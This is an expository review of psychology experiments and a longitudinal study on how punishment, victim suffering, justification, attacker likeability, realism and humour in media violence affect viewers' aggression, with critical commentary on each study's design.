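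An effect size shows how large the difference in noise was. The version used here, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around the average. The standard deviations were 167.6 for players who earned points and 88.3 for players who lost them. If the groups were about the same size,

$$d \approx \frac{177.0 - 125.0}{\sqrt{(167.6^2 + 88.3^2)/2}} \approx 0.39.$$

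This difference is modest. Scores also varied widely among the players who earned points. Their standard deviation was almost as large as their average, and a noise score cannot fall below zero, so a few students who chose very loud or long blasts probably raised the average considerably.

The experiment is hard to apply to television because the students earned the points themselves, whereas Bandura's children saw somebody else get a treat. Carnagey and Anderson pointed out that this difference could also change the effect of punishment. A viewer who sees an attacker punished may learn that violence has bad consequences, but a player who keeps losing points may just get frustrated. Students who found the game more frustrating also had higher hostility ratings, which fits this concern.

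The reward also changed how much violence players committed. In the first experiment, players who earned points killed about 81 pedestrians each, and players who lost points killed about 24. The researchers rightly took this as proof that the points had worked, but it also means that players who earned points spent much more of their 20 minutes killing people. The extra noise could therefore come from the reward, the additional practice, or both. A film avoids this problem because the viewer cannot change the amount of violence in it.

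Carnagey and Anderson concluded that rewarded violence makes people more aggressive through aggressive thoughts rather than hostile feelings, because behaviour followed the same pattern as the word test. The argument is reasonable, but it compares averages from different groups of students. Measuring thoughts, feelings and behaviour in the same people would give stronger evidence, because it would show whether those who completed more words aggressively also chose louder noise. The experiment also had no version in which killing neither earned nor lost points, so it leaves open whether unpunished violence has the same effect as rewarded violence.

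### The boxer who died

Seeing the victim's pain could discourage imitation in much the same way as seeing the attacker punished. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a viewer who identifies with the attacker may experience the victim's suffering as a penalty, which would make the attack less rewarding. They add that researchers have done little to test this.

Gordon's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Viewing Physical Consequences of Violence on Perceptions and Aggressiveness* (1973), describes one of the main experiments, an unpublished study by Tannenbaum and Goranson. They made the participants angry, showed them a film of a prize fight, and then played each of them one of three recordings about the outcome. One recording described suffering and death, one described success and fame, and one went over the fight again. Those who heard about suffering and death were less punitive than the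 others. Anderson and colleagues mention two unpublished experiments of this type, in which participants who learnt that the losing boxer had died behaved less aggressively towards the person who had angered them.

The design has an advantage over most experiments on film violence, because everyone watched the same fight and only the recording differed. But the participants heard about the harm rather than seeing it, and the harm was a death, which is much more serious than a bruised face. News of a death might subdue anyone, whatever the cause. To test this, an experimenter could tell another group that the boxer had died in a road accident years later. If that group were just as restrained, the explanation would be the sad news and not the link between the punches and the death.

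Gordon also describes a published experiment by Bramel, Taub and Blum (1968), in which participants who saw the suffering of someone who had insulted them earlier were less punitive than participants who did not see it. This is weak evidence about television. The participants may have felt that the person had already been punished for the insult, which would give them no reason to be less punitive toward anyone else. A viewer who watches a stranger suffer on screen has not been insulted by that stranger.

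Hartmann (1969) came closer to testing pain on film. As Gordon reports, Hartmann made three films about boys playing basketball. In one, they played a vigorous game. In the other two, an argument led to a fist fight. One fight film focused on the attacker's punches, kicks and angry face. The other showed the victim in close-up, groaning and crying as he was knocked down. Before the film, an accomplice of the experimenter insulted some participants and made neutral remarks to the rest. After the film, all of them could give another person electric shocks in a supposed learning task.

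Both fight films increased aggression compared with the basketball game. Among participants who had not been insulted, those who saw the victim's pain gave less severe punishment than those who saw the attacker, but the difference could have been due to chance. After the film of the victim's pain, participants who had been insulted were more aggressive than those who had not. Gordon took this to mean that anger can overcome the restraint that seeing pain would otherwise produce. But insulted people might well give stronger shocks after any film, so this comparison does not show that seeing the victim's pain contributed to the difference.

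Anger cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants in the boxing experiment were angry too, and they still held back after hearing that the boxer had died. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the age of the fighters and the seriousness of the harm, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered.

Gordon then ran his own, larger experiment with 283 boys aged roughly 12 to 15. He used a scene from the film *The Chase* in which a sheriff takes a severe beating. One group saw the sheriff's blood, swollen face, stumbling and slurred speech. For a second group, Gordon hid the blood with filters and cut the other signs of injury. A third group saw a non-violent sequence with the same main characters. The boys then answered questions about how they would react in situations that might provoke them.

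The boys thought the version with visible injuries was more violent, so they had noticed the difference. Seeing the injuries did not change how aggressively they said they would react. This counts against a large effect on what boys of that age say they would do, but it doesn't show what they would actually do. Gordon had expected the injuries to affect viewers by making them anxious about their own aggression. Boys who were generally more anxious about aggression did give less aggressive answers, but this difference between boys doesn't show that the film had an effect.

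Anderson and colleagues also cite a 1985 experiment on attitudes. Malamuth and Check had participants listen to an account of a rape. Some heard that the victim was hurt and disgusted, and others heard that she became aroused and was not hurt. Those who heard about the harm were less likely to accept common false beliefs about rape. The experiment had no version that left out the victim's reaction, so hearing about pain could have weakened those beliefs, or the false account of arousal could have strengthened them.

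Anderson and colleagues concluded that there were too few studies to settle the question. The National Television Violence Study predicted that signs of pain reduce the learning of aggression. This is plausible, but it has much less support than the study's prediction about punishment.

### Getting used to other people's pain

Goranson also argued that showing pain could make viewers more aggressive. People usually find blood and suffering unpleasant, which helps stop them from hurting others. If they see enough of it on screen, they may react less and then find it easier to harm someone. He made this argument in the same 1969 review where he said that a painful aftermath restrains viewers and complained that television seldom shows one.

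The first part of the argument, that people get used to other people's pain, has good support. Goranson describes experiments in which Berger measured how much adults sweated while watching someone apparently receive a long series of electric shocks. Their reactions weakened as the series went on, even though the victim jerked convulsively at every shock. Lazarus and colleagues found a similar decline in people watching a film of a painful ritual operation on several victims in turn. According to Anderson and colleagues, even fairly brief exposure to violent media can dull people's physical reactions to real violence and make them less likely to help a victim.

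It is much less certain that a weaker reaction leads to more aggression. Goranson's best evidence came from the treatment of phobias. In 1967, Bandura, Grusec and Menlove had children who were afraid of dogs watch another child play happily with a cocker spaniel over several short sessions. Many of them could then play with that dog and with an unfamiliar one, and the improvement was still there a month later. A 1968 experiment got similar results with films. Goranson reasoned that if watching can remove a child's fear of dogs, watching violence might also remove the anxiety that stops viewers from acting violently.

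The dog films are an imperfect comparison. Nothing bad happened in them, so the children had good reason to conclude that dogs were safe, but a film that shows a victim bleeding and crying gives viewers no reason to conclude that violence is harmless. The comparison fits better with films in which viewers see attack after attack and nobody seems to get hurt. Goranson himself said that none of these experiments had been designed to study violence in the media, and that researchers would need to measure aggression directly.

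By 2003 researchers had found that people who react less negatively to violent scenes are more likely to behave aggressively. But aggressive people may mind violence less to begin with. Anderson and colleagues, who accept that people become desensitized, wrote that researchers had not yet established whether reduced arousal causes violent behaviour, and that few had tried to test it.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right, because the short-term effects of showing pain may differ from the long-term ones. The boxing experiments measured aggression soon after a single film, whereas desensitization builds up with repetition. Whether a child should see the results of one beating is therefore a different question from whether a broadcaster should show them every night. To answer the second question, researchers would have to show one group many violent programmes with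 visible suffering and another group the same programmes with the suffering removed, then compare the groups' aggression weeks later.

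## Experiments on justified violence and likeable attackers

A film can also affect how viewers judge an attack by giving the attacker a good reason or making him likeable. The National Television Violence Study predicted that both would encourage imitation. Psychologists tested the effect of a good reason mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, often with the same few minutes of *Champion*, a boxing film starring Kirk Douglas. They changed only the story that introduced the fight.

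### One fight, four introductions

*The context of observed violence* (Geen and Stonner, 1972) describes a typical experiment with 80 male students. Each student was paired with a man who was secretly working for the experimenter. The two sat in separate booths, supposedly for a study of how punishment affects learning.

The student stated some opinions, and the accomplice replied with electric shocks. Half the students received two shocks, supposedly to signal agreement, and half received ten, to signal disagreement. On a 100-point scale, students who received ten shocks then rated their anger at 52 on average, and the others rated theirs at 35. The ten shocks did provoke the students, although those who received two were also somewhat angry.

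The experimenter then read out one of four introductions and showed six minutes of the film, in which a boxer called Dunne savagely beats another called Kelly. Some students heard that Kelly had once badly beaten Dunne, who was eager to get even. Some heard that the two men were professionals who bore each other no ill will. The rest heard that Kelly wanted revenge. Half of these students were told nothing more, so they saw his revenge fail, and the other half were told that he later recovered and won.

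After the film, the student gave the accomplice information about it, and the accomplice made 15 planned mistakes in using that information. The student had to punish each mistake with a shock at one of ten strengths. The scores therefore measure how severely students punished someone when instructed to, which is quite different from starting a fight.

| Introduction to the fight | Average shock given by provoked students | Average shock given by unprovoked students |
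|---|---|---|
| Dunne gets his revenge | 6.29 | 4.72 |
| Kelly gets his revenge later | 6.63 | 4.87 |
| Professional fight | 5.16 | 6.82 |
| Kelly fails to get his revenge | 4.94 | 4.91 |

Provoked students gave stronger shocks when they believed that the revenge had succeeded than when they believed it had failed. It made no difference that Kelly took a terrible beating first. But this comparison at least partly tests the effect of reward, because a boxer who gets his revenge has got what he wanted. Comparing revenge with a professional fight is a better test of motive, but among provoked students the difference in shocks was not statistically significant. With only ten men in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

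Students in all eight groups rated the film about equally violent and equally exciting. This is a strength of the design, because if one introduction had simply made the fight more exciting, the ratings should have differed. But the introduction could still have affected students independently of the film. A man who has just received ten shocks and then hears about a boxer longing to get even may start thinking about getting even himself. To check this, the experimenters would have needed a group that heard the story but did not see the fight.

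Geen and Stonner attributed the results to disinhibition, and asked the students afterwards how much they had held back. The provoked students who saw Dunne get his revenge reported the least restraint, scoring 64 on a scale where higher meant less restraint. The other provoked groups scored 36 or lower. But among the provoked students, those who heard that Kelly eventually won gave the strongest shocks, even though they reported about as much restraint as those who heard that he failed. Geen and Stonner suggested that these students had learned from Kelly's beating how much harm revenge can bring. That might explain why they felt restrained, but not why they gave such strong shocks.

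### Whose beating is deserved

Leonard Berkowitz and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin developed this kind of experiment during a dispute about catharsis, the idea that angry people can work off their aggression by watching violence. An earlier experiment by Seymour Feshbach seemed to support catharsis. As Mueller (1976) recounts, Bandura thought that Feshbach's violent film had distracted viewers from their anger simply because it was more interesting than the other film. Berkowitz and Rawlings suggested instead that violence which looks unjustified may arouse feelings incompatible with aggression, such as guilt or sympathy.

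Berkowitz and Rawlings reported their experiment in *Effects of film violence on inhibitions against subsequent aggression* (1963). They treated the beating of a disliked villain as justified in itself, according to *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal* (Lachlan, 2003), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research. Provoked participants who saw justified violence expressed more aggressive attitudes towards other people.

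Later experimenters measured aggression by the electric shocks participants gave, and varied the reasons for the violence. In a 1967 experiment by Berkowitz and Geen, provoked participants retaliated more strongly if they had heard that the beaten boxer was a scoundrel who deserved it. In Meyer (1972) and Berkowitz and Powers (1979), as Lachlan describes them, violence seemed more justified when the victim was unpleasant and the attacker was paying him back for something he had done. For contrast, Berkowitz and Powers used an attacker who enjoyed watching someone suffer. Both the 1972 and 1979 experiments found more aggression after the justified version.

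These comparisons don't show which version caused the difference. A justified beating might make viewers more aggressive, or an unjustified one might make them less aggressive, as Berkowitz and Rawlings had suggested. The National Television Violence Study predicted both effects, but experimenters can separate them only by including people who have seen no violence.

*Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to "Justified" and "Less Justified" Movie Violence* (1974) describes an experiment with such a group, young offenders living in an institution. An accomplice either insulted the participants or treated them neutrally. Two thirds of them then watched a film of a short prize fight, and the rest saw no film. The film's introduction described the losing boxer either as a callous man who exploited others or as someone more sympathetic. Among the insulted participants, those who saw the exploiter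 beaten gave stronger shocks than those who saw no film, but only "somewhat" stronger shocks than those who saw the sympathetic man beaten. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the film increased aggression than that justifying the violence did. It also shows that the pattern was not limited to university students.

In *A Naive Psychological Analysis of Counteraggression*, Carpenter and Darley (1978) showed people a videotaped fight. Those who saw only the fight thought the man who started it was morally wrong. Others also saw the events leading up to it, including the other man's earlier aggression, and found the attack acceptable. Both groups recognised the attack as aggressive, but those who saw the earlier events placed more of the responsibility on the other man. This is good evidence that knowing what led to violence changes how people judge it morally, but it does not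 show that viewers who approve of an attack become more likely to attack someone themselves.

### Revenge, self-defence and the angry viewer

Hoyt's 1970 experiment is hard to explain by moral approval alone. Geen and Stonner report that angry participants in that experiment were more aggressive when they believed a filmed beating was revenge than when they believed it was self-defence. Most people would consider self-defence the better excuse, so if viewers become aggressive because they think the violence is right, self-defence should have had at least as strong an effect.

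Revenge may have had a stronger effect because it matched the participants' own situation. The accomplice had just hurt them, and they were about to get a chance to retaliate. A boxer taking revenge on an old enemy gave them an example to follow. Self-defense did not fit their situation, because the accomplice was no longer attacking them.

Anger in the attacker may also matter. Comstock's *Television Portrayals and Aggressive Behavior* proposes that a portrayal is more likely to lead to aggression if it suggests that the violence is justified, socially acceptable, malicious, or rewarded. Comstock presented these as hypotheses with some support. Revenge can involve both justification and malice, so an experiment that compares revenge with a friendly professional fight cannot show whether viewers responded to the boxer's grievance or to his hatred.

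The students who had received only two shocks in the 1972 experiment reacted in the opposite way to the provoked students. They gave their strongest shocks, averaging 6.82, after the fight between professionals, and shocks below 5 after any of the stories about revenge. This reversal was probably not due to chance, because Geen and Stonner had found the same one in an earlier experiment, which they published in 1973. Provoked men were more aggressive after a revenge fight, and unprovoked men after a professional one.

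Geen and Stonner thought that unprovoked students had no grudge to settle and gave shocks mainly because the experimenter had told them to, much like a boxer who fights because it is his job. In their account, viewers compare their own motive with the attacker's and feel less restraint when the two match. This explanation fits both halves of the table and Hoyt's result. But it implies that no single kind of justification is risky for everyone, which the National Television Violence Study's prediction does not allow for. Someone watching television at the end of a pleasant evening is more like the unprovoked students than the provoked ones.

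Researchers may also have been too quick to call the provoked participants angry. Wienir (1975), in *Do You Have to be Angry to be Aggressive?*, objected that the *Champion* experimenters attributed these participants' aggression to anger without testing whether the angriest were the most aggressive. Wienir tried to separate anger from provocation in an experiment with 32 primary-school boys. Each boy stacked blocks on a desk that could vibrate, and believed that a boy from another school was doing the same. Some boys' desks were shaken repeatedly, supposedly by this opponent. Every boy could press a pedal to shake the opponent's desk.

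Before the game, each boy watched a short film of two boys either playing marbles peacefully or fighting over their game. Wienir treated a clear rise in blood pressure as a sign of anger. Boys whose desks had been shaken shook the opponent's desk more, and accounting for blood pressure hardly changed this result. The fighting film did not make boys press the pedal significantly more often, though there were signs that provoked boys who had seen it held the pedal down for longer. Blood pressure is a crude measure of anger in a child who is racing to win a toy, and the groups were tiny. Still, it is safer to say that the justification experiments apply to people who have just been provoked than to say that they apply to angry people.

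Several of the *Champion* experiments also linked the accomplice to the film. Wienir notes that the accomplice was sometimes introduced as "Kirk", the first name of the film's star. Participants were more aggressive towards an accomplice with such a link in some experiments, but not in others. An ordinary television viewer would rarely have just quarrelled with someone who shares the actor's name.

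### Heroes and identification

Heroes usually have good reasons for fighting, so experiments with heroes tend to test likeability and justification together. Hwang cites a 1983 experiment by Liss, Reinhardt and Fredriksen, in which children behaved more aggressively after a violent cartoon with superheroes than after violent cartoons without them. This supports the idea that violence by heroes is more likely to make viewers aggressive, but superheroes also usually win and earn everyone's approval, so the children may have been responding to the good cause, the victory or the approval.

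Hwang also cites a 1995 experiment with *Power Rangers*, a series about teenagers who fight monsters, as evidence that children imitate kind attackers more than unkind ones. Boyatzis, Matillo and Nesbitt found that children who had watched an episode were far more aggressive than children who had not. But they did not test an episode in which unpleasant characters did the same kicks, so the experiment cannot show that the heroes' kindness contributed to the aggression.

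There is better evidence that kindness makes children like a character. In 1977 Zillmann and Cantor showed children a short film whose main character was kind, unkind or neutral, and the children liked the kind character much more than the unkind one. Hoffner (1996) studied wishful identification (wanting to be like a character) among children aged 7 to 12. The kinder and more helpful a character was, the more the children wanted to be like him or her. Hwang reports that whether the character used violence made no difference. So a hero's violence may not put children off, but it does not seem to be why they admire him.

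Children can still copy a character they don't admire. The nursery-school children who imitated the winner disapproved of him, though they might have imitated him more if they had liked him.

Leyens and Picus (1973) asked some of their adult participants to imagine themselves as the winner of a filmed fight, and those who had been provoked then behaved more aggressively. This tests identification better than comparing two cartoons does, because the experimenters can use the same film for everyone. However, imagining oneself throwing punches is also mental rehearsal, which Bandura thought would help viewers remember an act. People who watch a film for pleasure may identify with its hero less deliberately.

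In other research, viewers have chosen whom to identify with. *Wishful Identification With Violent Video Game Characters Leads to Aggressive Behaviors* (Dolan, 2010) describes a 2007 experiment in which Konijn and colleagues had Dutch teenage boys play either a violent or a non-violent game. The boys could then blast a supposed opponent with noise, after being told that the loudest levels might permanently damage his hearing. The most aggressive boys were those who had played a violent game and wished they were like its main character. But the researchers randomly assigned only the games, not whom the boys identified with. Boys who were already aggressive may have been more likely to admire a violent character, so the headline's "leads to" is too strong a claim about identification.

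Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2003 that a viewer's identification with a character and the attractiveness of the perpetrator can both change the effect of media violence, but that the results were partly inconsistent.

### Separating the attacker from the motive

Lachlan argued that the justification experiments had the same problem in reverse. Attackers with good reasons were nearly always likeable, and those without were nearly always unpleasant. Researchers had concluded that justification increased aggression, but the cause might have been the attacker's likeability. No experiment had examined the effect of a likeable attacker with a bad reason.

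This criticism is strongest for experiments that presented a beating as justified because the victim was a scoundrel. It is weaker for Geen and Stonner's, where the main difference between the introductions was whether a boxer wanted revenge. But students may have sympathised with a man who had once been badly beaten, so likeability may also have differed between the versions.

Lachlan thought the missing combinations were common on television. Hwang's figures support this for heroes, who often fought without justification, but not for villains, who very rarely had a justification.

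Lachlan used the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory to predict how viewers would respond. According to the theory, people are uncomfortable when their feelings about a person conflict with their feelings about what that person does. A viewer who sees a favourite character attack someone out of greed can resolve the conflict by liking the character less or by minding the attack less. The theory does not specify which will happen, so Lachlan treated this as an open question. If viewers mind the attack less, unjustified violence by a hero could be more harmful than researchers had assumed.

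In the experiment, 225 students read background information and then watched four minutes of professional wrestling. A wrestler called Triple H enters the ring, and another, Rob Van Dam, attacks him from behind and hits him in the face with a title belt, bloodying his mouth and nose. Lachlan varied how the background information described Van Dam, who was either an honest family man who gave to charity, a cheat accused of domestic violence, or described in neutral terms. Lachlan also varied the motive. Students read that the company's owner had forced Van Dam to attack so that he and others would keep their jobs, that Van Dam wanted money and status, or that nobody knew why he did it. Lachlan combined each character with each motive, which made nine groups of about 25 students.

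The students rated how much Triple H had deserved the attack. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more deserved, along with simple averages for each row and column.

| Attacker | Acceptable motive | Selfish motive | Unknown motive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 3.10 | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| Disliked | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Neutral | 3.38 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.18 |
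| Average | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | |

Lachlan predicted that students would find the attack more acceptable from a liked attacker with an acceptable motive than from a neutral attacker whose motive was unknown. Acceptance was instead highest for the neutral attacker, averaging 3.58 against 3.10 for the liked one, though this difference could have been due to chance. As Lachlan predicted, students found the attack less acceptable from a disliked attacker with a selfish motive than from the neutral attacker. Lachlan also expected students to enjoy the clip more when the motive was acceptable and less when it was selfish, but neither happened.

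The gap between liked and disliked attackers was 0.35 points and the gap between acceptable and selfish motives was 0.38, which gives no reason to think that likeability matters more than a good motive. Lachlan suggested from these results that viewers' feelings about an attacker may matter more than his motive, because only the attacker's character had a statistically significant overall effect. But that effect came mainly from the gap between disliked and neutral attackers.

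The motive was also a poor test of justification. Triple H had done nothing to provoke the attack, and an employer's orders are a weak excuse for hitting a man in the face with a belt. When Lachlan tested the motives on 20 other students, they rated the acceptable one only 4.63 out of 7, where 4 was neutral. In the boxing experiments, the victim had often wronged the attacker. A stronger motive might have made a larger difference.

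Lachlan was most concerned with how the students then judged responses to a conflict. They read about Joe, a likeable student who meets Tony, a bully who has threatened to knock him unconscious. They chose the most acceptable of 15 responses, which ranged from very helpful to extremely violent, and marked any others they would accept. The planned comparisons showed no difference between groups in the response that students considered most acceptable. But when Lachlan looked at the full range of responses that at least half of a group accepted, it extended into mild aggression only for students who had seen a liked attacker with a selfish motive.

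This fits the concern raised by Lachlan's theory, but the evidence is weak. In a group of 25, one or two students could push a response above 50%, and Lachlan did not report a statistical test of the difference. The students were also judging what Joe might do. Nobody provoked them or gave them a chance to hurt anyone, so the thesis's claim that violence by liked characters "can facilitate hostile responses" is too strong.

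### Good causes in games and recent films

Later work on video games gave the opposite result to the boxing experiments. In 2013, Gitter and colleagues reported that people who played a violent game to protect a friend were less aggressive afterwards than people who played with a more morally ambiguous motive. Those protecting a friend were still slightly more aggressive than people who played a non-violent game, but this difference was not statistically significant.

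One possible reason is that protecting a friend makes people think of helping, while revenge makes them think of an enemy and a grievance. The boxing experiments tested revenge far more often than rescue. In Hwang's data, good characters often fought to protect someone's life, so the game may be closer to a typical hero's violence than the boxing match is. But players choose every shot themselves, so their experience may not carry over to viewers.

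Research on recent films has looked more at what audiences will accept. In 2018, Romer and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center showed American parents scenes of gun violence from popular films, edited to resemble films rated PG-13, which warns parents about material unsuitable for children under 13. Parents were less upset by shootings that seemed justified. On average, they thought films with these scenes were suitable from about age 15, compared with 16 when the shootings seemed unjustified. If parents act on these judgements, their children will see justified violence at a younger age than unjustified violence, whether or not justified violence is more likely to make them aggressive.

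## Realism and humour, in the laboratory and over fifteen years

Violence can be realistic in several senses. A news report of a riot shows real events. A police drama tells an invented story, but in streets and offices like those its viewers know. A child may also believe that a programme shows what life is like, whatever its makers intended. *Realism of Violent Content, Real World Violence on Television, and Their Effects* (Tukachinsky, 2013) adds to these convincing acting and visual effects, which can make even an invented world look real.

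Coders for the National Television Violence Study recorded whether a programme's events could happen in the real world. Experimenters mostly varied whether viewers thought they were watching real events. The main long-term study asked children how closely violent programmes resembled life. These are different kinds of realism, and evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, an adult can know that every shooting in a police drama is staged and still believe, from watching it, that police officers shoot someone most weeks.

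### The same riot as news and as fiction

Seymour Feshbach ran one of the first experiments on this question for the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior. Forty boys and girls aged 9 to 11 watched a six-minute film of a campus riot, which combined newsreel clips with parts of a Hollywood film. Feshbach told a random half that it was an NBC newsreel and the other half that it came from a Hollywood studio. Each child then played a guessing game with an adult and responded to the adult's mistakes by pressing buttons that supposedly sent noises of varying loudness into the adult's earphones.

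Children who thought the riot was real chose louder noises than those who thought it was make-believe. If the label had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Both groups saw the same pictures, so neither the amount of violence nor the quality of the acting can explain the gap.

The children who thought the film was fiction also chose quieter noises than children who had seen no aggressive programme. The committee does not report the same comparison for the children who thought they were watching news. Perhaps the news label had no effect and the fiction label calmed the children down. That would fit both Feshbach's belief in catharsis and the idea that violent scenes remind viewers of the rules against violence.

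Other evidence for a calming effect is weak. Feshbach and Singer (1971) gave boys in institutions six weeks of either violent or non-violent television, and in some cases the boys who watched non-violent television were more aggressive. When Wells repeated the experiment, the boys who watched the less violent programmes were again more aggressive in what they said, which Wells attributed to annoyance at losing their action series. But the boys who watched the more violent programmes were more physically aggressive, the reverse of the earlier result. Feshbach's finding that violence labelled as fiction made children less aggressive than no violence at all came from only about 20 children under each label, so it needed repeating before anyone relied on it.

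The difference between news and fiction has better support, because other researchers found it too. Berkowitz and Alioto (1973) provoked male students and then showed them a war film, described either as a documentary or as a Hollywood production. Students who believed the fighting was real were more aggressive when they later had a chance to give electric shocks. Geen (1975) found that violence described as real left participants more aggressive and more aroused than violence described as staged. Atkin (1983) showed older primary-school children a fight presented either as news or as entertainment, and the news version led to more aggression.

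Geen's finding about arousal suggests that the news label could raise aggression because real fighting is more exciting than staged fighting, rather than because of what viewers learn about life. The committee describes a research programme in which Percy Tannenbaum tested whether an exciting film strengthens whatever people do next, regardless of its subject. Students who had watched an erotic film were more aggressive than students who had watched a violent one. The difference between excitement and learning matters outside the laboratory, because excitement wears off soon after a programme ends, whereas a child who concludes that people really do settle arguments with their fists may go on believing it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need violent footage that excites nobody, and the committee doubted that anyone could make it.

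A label can only work on viewers who understand it, and the youngest often cannot tell fantasy from reality. They also have trouble following the story. In an experiment the committee describes, Leifer and Roberts showed 271 children and teenagers complete programmes chosen to suit their ages, then asked why the characters had used violence and what happened as a result. Kindergarten children answered about a third of the questions correctly and third-graders about half, compared with 95% for the oldest pupils. Feshbach's participants were all at least nine, so his results give no reason to expect that calling a programme "just a story" would protect a four-year-old.

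### Cartoons

The earlier experiment with superhero cartoons casts some doubt on the prediction that cartoons are fairly safe, at least for anyone old enough to recognise them as unreal. That prediction follows if viewers imitate violence less when they know it is unreal. Stein and Friedrich (1971) tested cartoons over a longer period, with 52 boys and 45 girls aged between three and a half and five and a half. Observers recorded how the children behaved at nursery school for three weeks before the viewing began, during the four weeks of viewing, and for two weeks afterwards. Each child watched twelve 20-minute episodes of one of three kinds: *Batman* or *Superman* cartoons, children's films about nature and travel, or *Misterogers Neighborhood*, a gentle series about sharing and coping with frustration.

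Overall, the three diets made no significant difference to aggression. The cartoons seemed to matter only for children who were aggressive at the start. Among them, those who saw the nature films became much less aggressive, while those who saw the cartoons hardly changed. Children who score unusually high on any imperfect measure tend to score closer to average the next time, so the aggressive children would probably have seemed calmer whatever they watched. The committee reasonably read the cartoon group's result as a sign that the cartoons had kept their aggression up.

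The cartoons had a different effect on children from better-off families, who became more helpful and cooperative after watching them. Batman and Superman spend much of their time rescuing people, so these children may have imitated the rescuing rather than the fighting.

None of this is strong evidence against the prediction about realism, because most children of that age cannot reliably tell that a cartoon is unreal. Older participants make a better test, especially university students, who almost certainly know that cartoon characters are not real. Anderson, Gentile and Buckley (2007) had children aged 9 to 12 and university students play video games. Some of the games were violent but had cartoon-like characters, and the industry considered them suitable for children. Participants who played these games later gave an opponent more loud blasts of noise than those who played non-violent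 games.

Unreal violence can therefore still make people more aggressive, although a player who controls the character may react differently from a viewer. This is consistent with the prediction that realism adds to the effect, but it makes Feshbach's calming effect look less general. He found that children who believed the violence was fictional were less aggressive afterwards than children who saw no violence. The experiment with games suggests that broadcasters can't rely on a fantasy setting as a safeguard.

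### Violence played for laughs

A test of the National Television Violence Study's prediction about humour would compare people who saw a violent act, people who saw a funny version of the same act, and people who saw no violence. The best-known experiments on humour and aggression used a different design.

Berkowitz (1970) had young women listen to a recording of either an insulting comedian or a milder one, then judge a job applicant. Those who heard the insults judged the applicant more harshly. This suggests that hostile jokes can encourage hostility, but the recording contained no physical violence, unlike a cartoon in which a cat hits a dog with a baseball bat. Both recordings were comedy, so the study also cannot show what humour adds to hostility.

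Jokes without hostility sometimes seem to have the opposite effect on angry people. Baron and Ball (1974) provoked male students and then showed some of them funny, nonaggressive cartoons. These students were less aggressive when giving shocks than students who had looked at neutral pictures. They may have been too amused to stay angry. A slapstick fight is both funny and violent, and these two experiments don't show which quality would have more effect on the viewer's aggression.

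In Tannenbaum's preliminary results, students who watched a humorous film were more aggressive afterwards than students who watched a neutral one, whether the measure was shocks or poor ratings that might damage someone's career. An aggressive film raised aggression even more. Tannenbaum attributed the effects to arousal. Perhaps a very funny film excites people enough to strengthen their anger, while a few mild cartoons distract them from it. That is a guess, because the experiments' materials differed in more than how funny they were.

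Slight evidence suggests that enjoying violence matters, whether or not it is funny. Liebert and Baron (1971) showed 136 children either three and a half minutes of the crime series *The Untouchables* or an equally long film of a track race. Each child could then press one button to help another child win a game or another to make the game's handle painfully hot. Those who had watched the crime series held down the "hurt" button for longer. Ekman and colleagues analysed the same children's faces as they watched. Boys of five and six who looked happy or interested during the violence were more willing to hurt the other child than boys who looked unhappy or bored, but girls of that age showed no such pattern.

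If jokes make violence more enjoyable, they might make it riskier for some young boys. But Ekman and colleagues did not decide which boys would smile, and a boy may smile at violence because he already likes hurting people. *The Untouchables* also wasn't a comedy. The prediction about humour is among the least tested on the National Television Violence Study's list, even though humorous violence is common on television.

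### Children followed into adulthood

All of these experiments measured aggression within minutes or weeks. In *Longitudinal Relations Between Children's Exposure to TV Violence…* (2003), L. Rowell Huesmann and colleagues followed up a group of children they had first studied in the Chicago area in the late 1970s, when the children were between 6 and 10. About 15 years later, they interviewed 329 of them and collected official records, such as criminal convictions, for 450.

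As children, the participants had told the researchers which violent programmes they watched and how often. To measure perceived realism, the researchers asked them how accurately such programmes showed real life. The programmes ranged from the police series *Starsky and Hutch* to *Road Runner* cartoons, in which a coyote repeatedly survives falls from cliffs. To measure identification, the researchers asked the children how much they behaved like particular aggressive characters. The measure of adult aggression combined several kinds of evidence, including reports from the participants themselves and from a spouse or friend.

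Children who had watched more violence grew up to be somewhat more aggressive. The correlation was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that childhood viewing could account for about 4% of the differences in aggression among both men and women. Anderson and colleagues, who included Huesmann, warn against dismissing small shares. They give the example of baseball, where differences in skill explain about 0.3% of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit in one attempt, but add up over a season to decide championships.

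The relationship looks stronger when the heaviest viewers are compared with everyone else. Men who had been in the top fifth for watching violence as children had criminal convictions at more than three times the rate of other men. Women in the top fifth were over four times as likely as other women to say that they had punched, beaten or choked another adult. But only about 35 of the women interviewed were in that fifth, so a handful of them could produce such a ratio.

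Perceived realism and identification also predicted adult aggression. Like the link between viewing and aggression, these results held after the researchers controlled for the family's socioeconomic status, the child's intellectual ability, and several aspects of parenting. Controlling for ability is important because a child who finds stories hard to follow may take them more literally and may also do badly at school, which could itself lead to aggression.

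At least 121 of the people with official records gave no interview. If the most aggressive people were the hardest to find or the least willing to talk, the interviews would understate the group's aggression. Their absence could weaken or strengthen the correlations, depending on what they had watched.

### What a child's belief can show about a programme

Perceived realism depends on the child as much as on the programme. Two children can watch the same episode of *Starsky and Hutch* and disagree about how lifelike it is, and editing the episode could not remove that disagreement. When the child who found it lifelike becomes the more aggressive adult, the episode itself cannot explain the difference between them, because both children saw it.

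The difference may have come from their surroundings. A boy who has seen fights in his street and police at his door could be right to say that a violent police series resembles life. His neighbourhood might make him aggressive whether or not he owned a television. Controlling for the family's status removes part of this problem, but families with the same income and education can live in neighbourhoods with very different amounts of violence.

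Identification is also difficult to interpret, because a child who says he behaves like an aggressive character may be accurately reporting how aggressive he is. Aggressive children tend to become aggressive adults, so his answer could predict his later behaviour even if he had never wanted to be like anyone on television.

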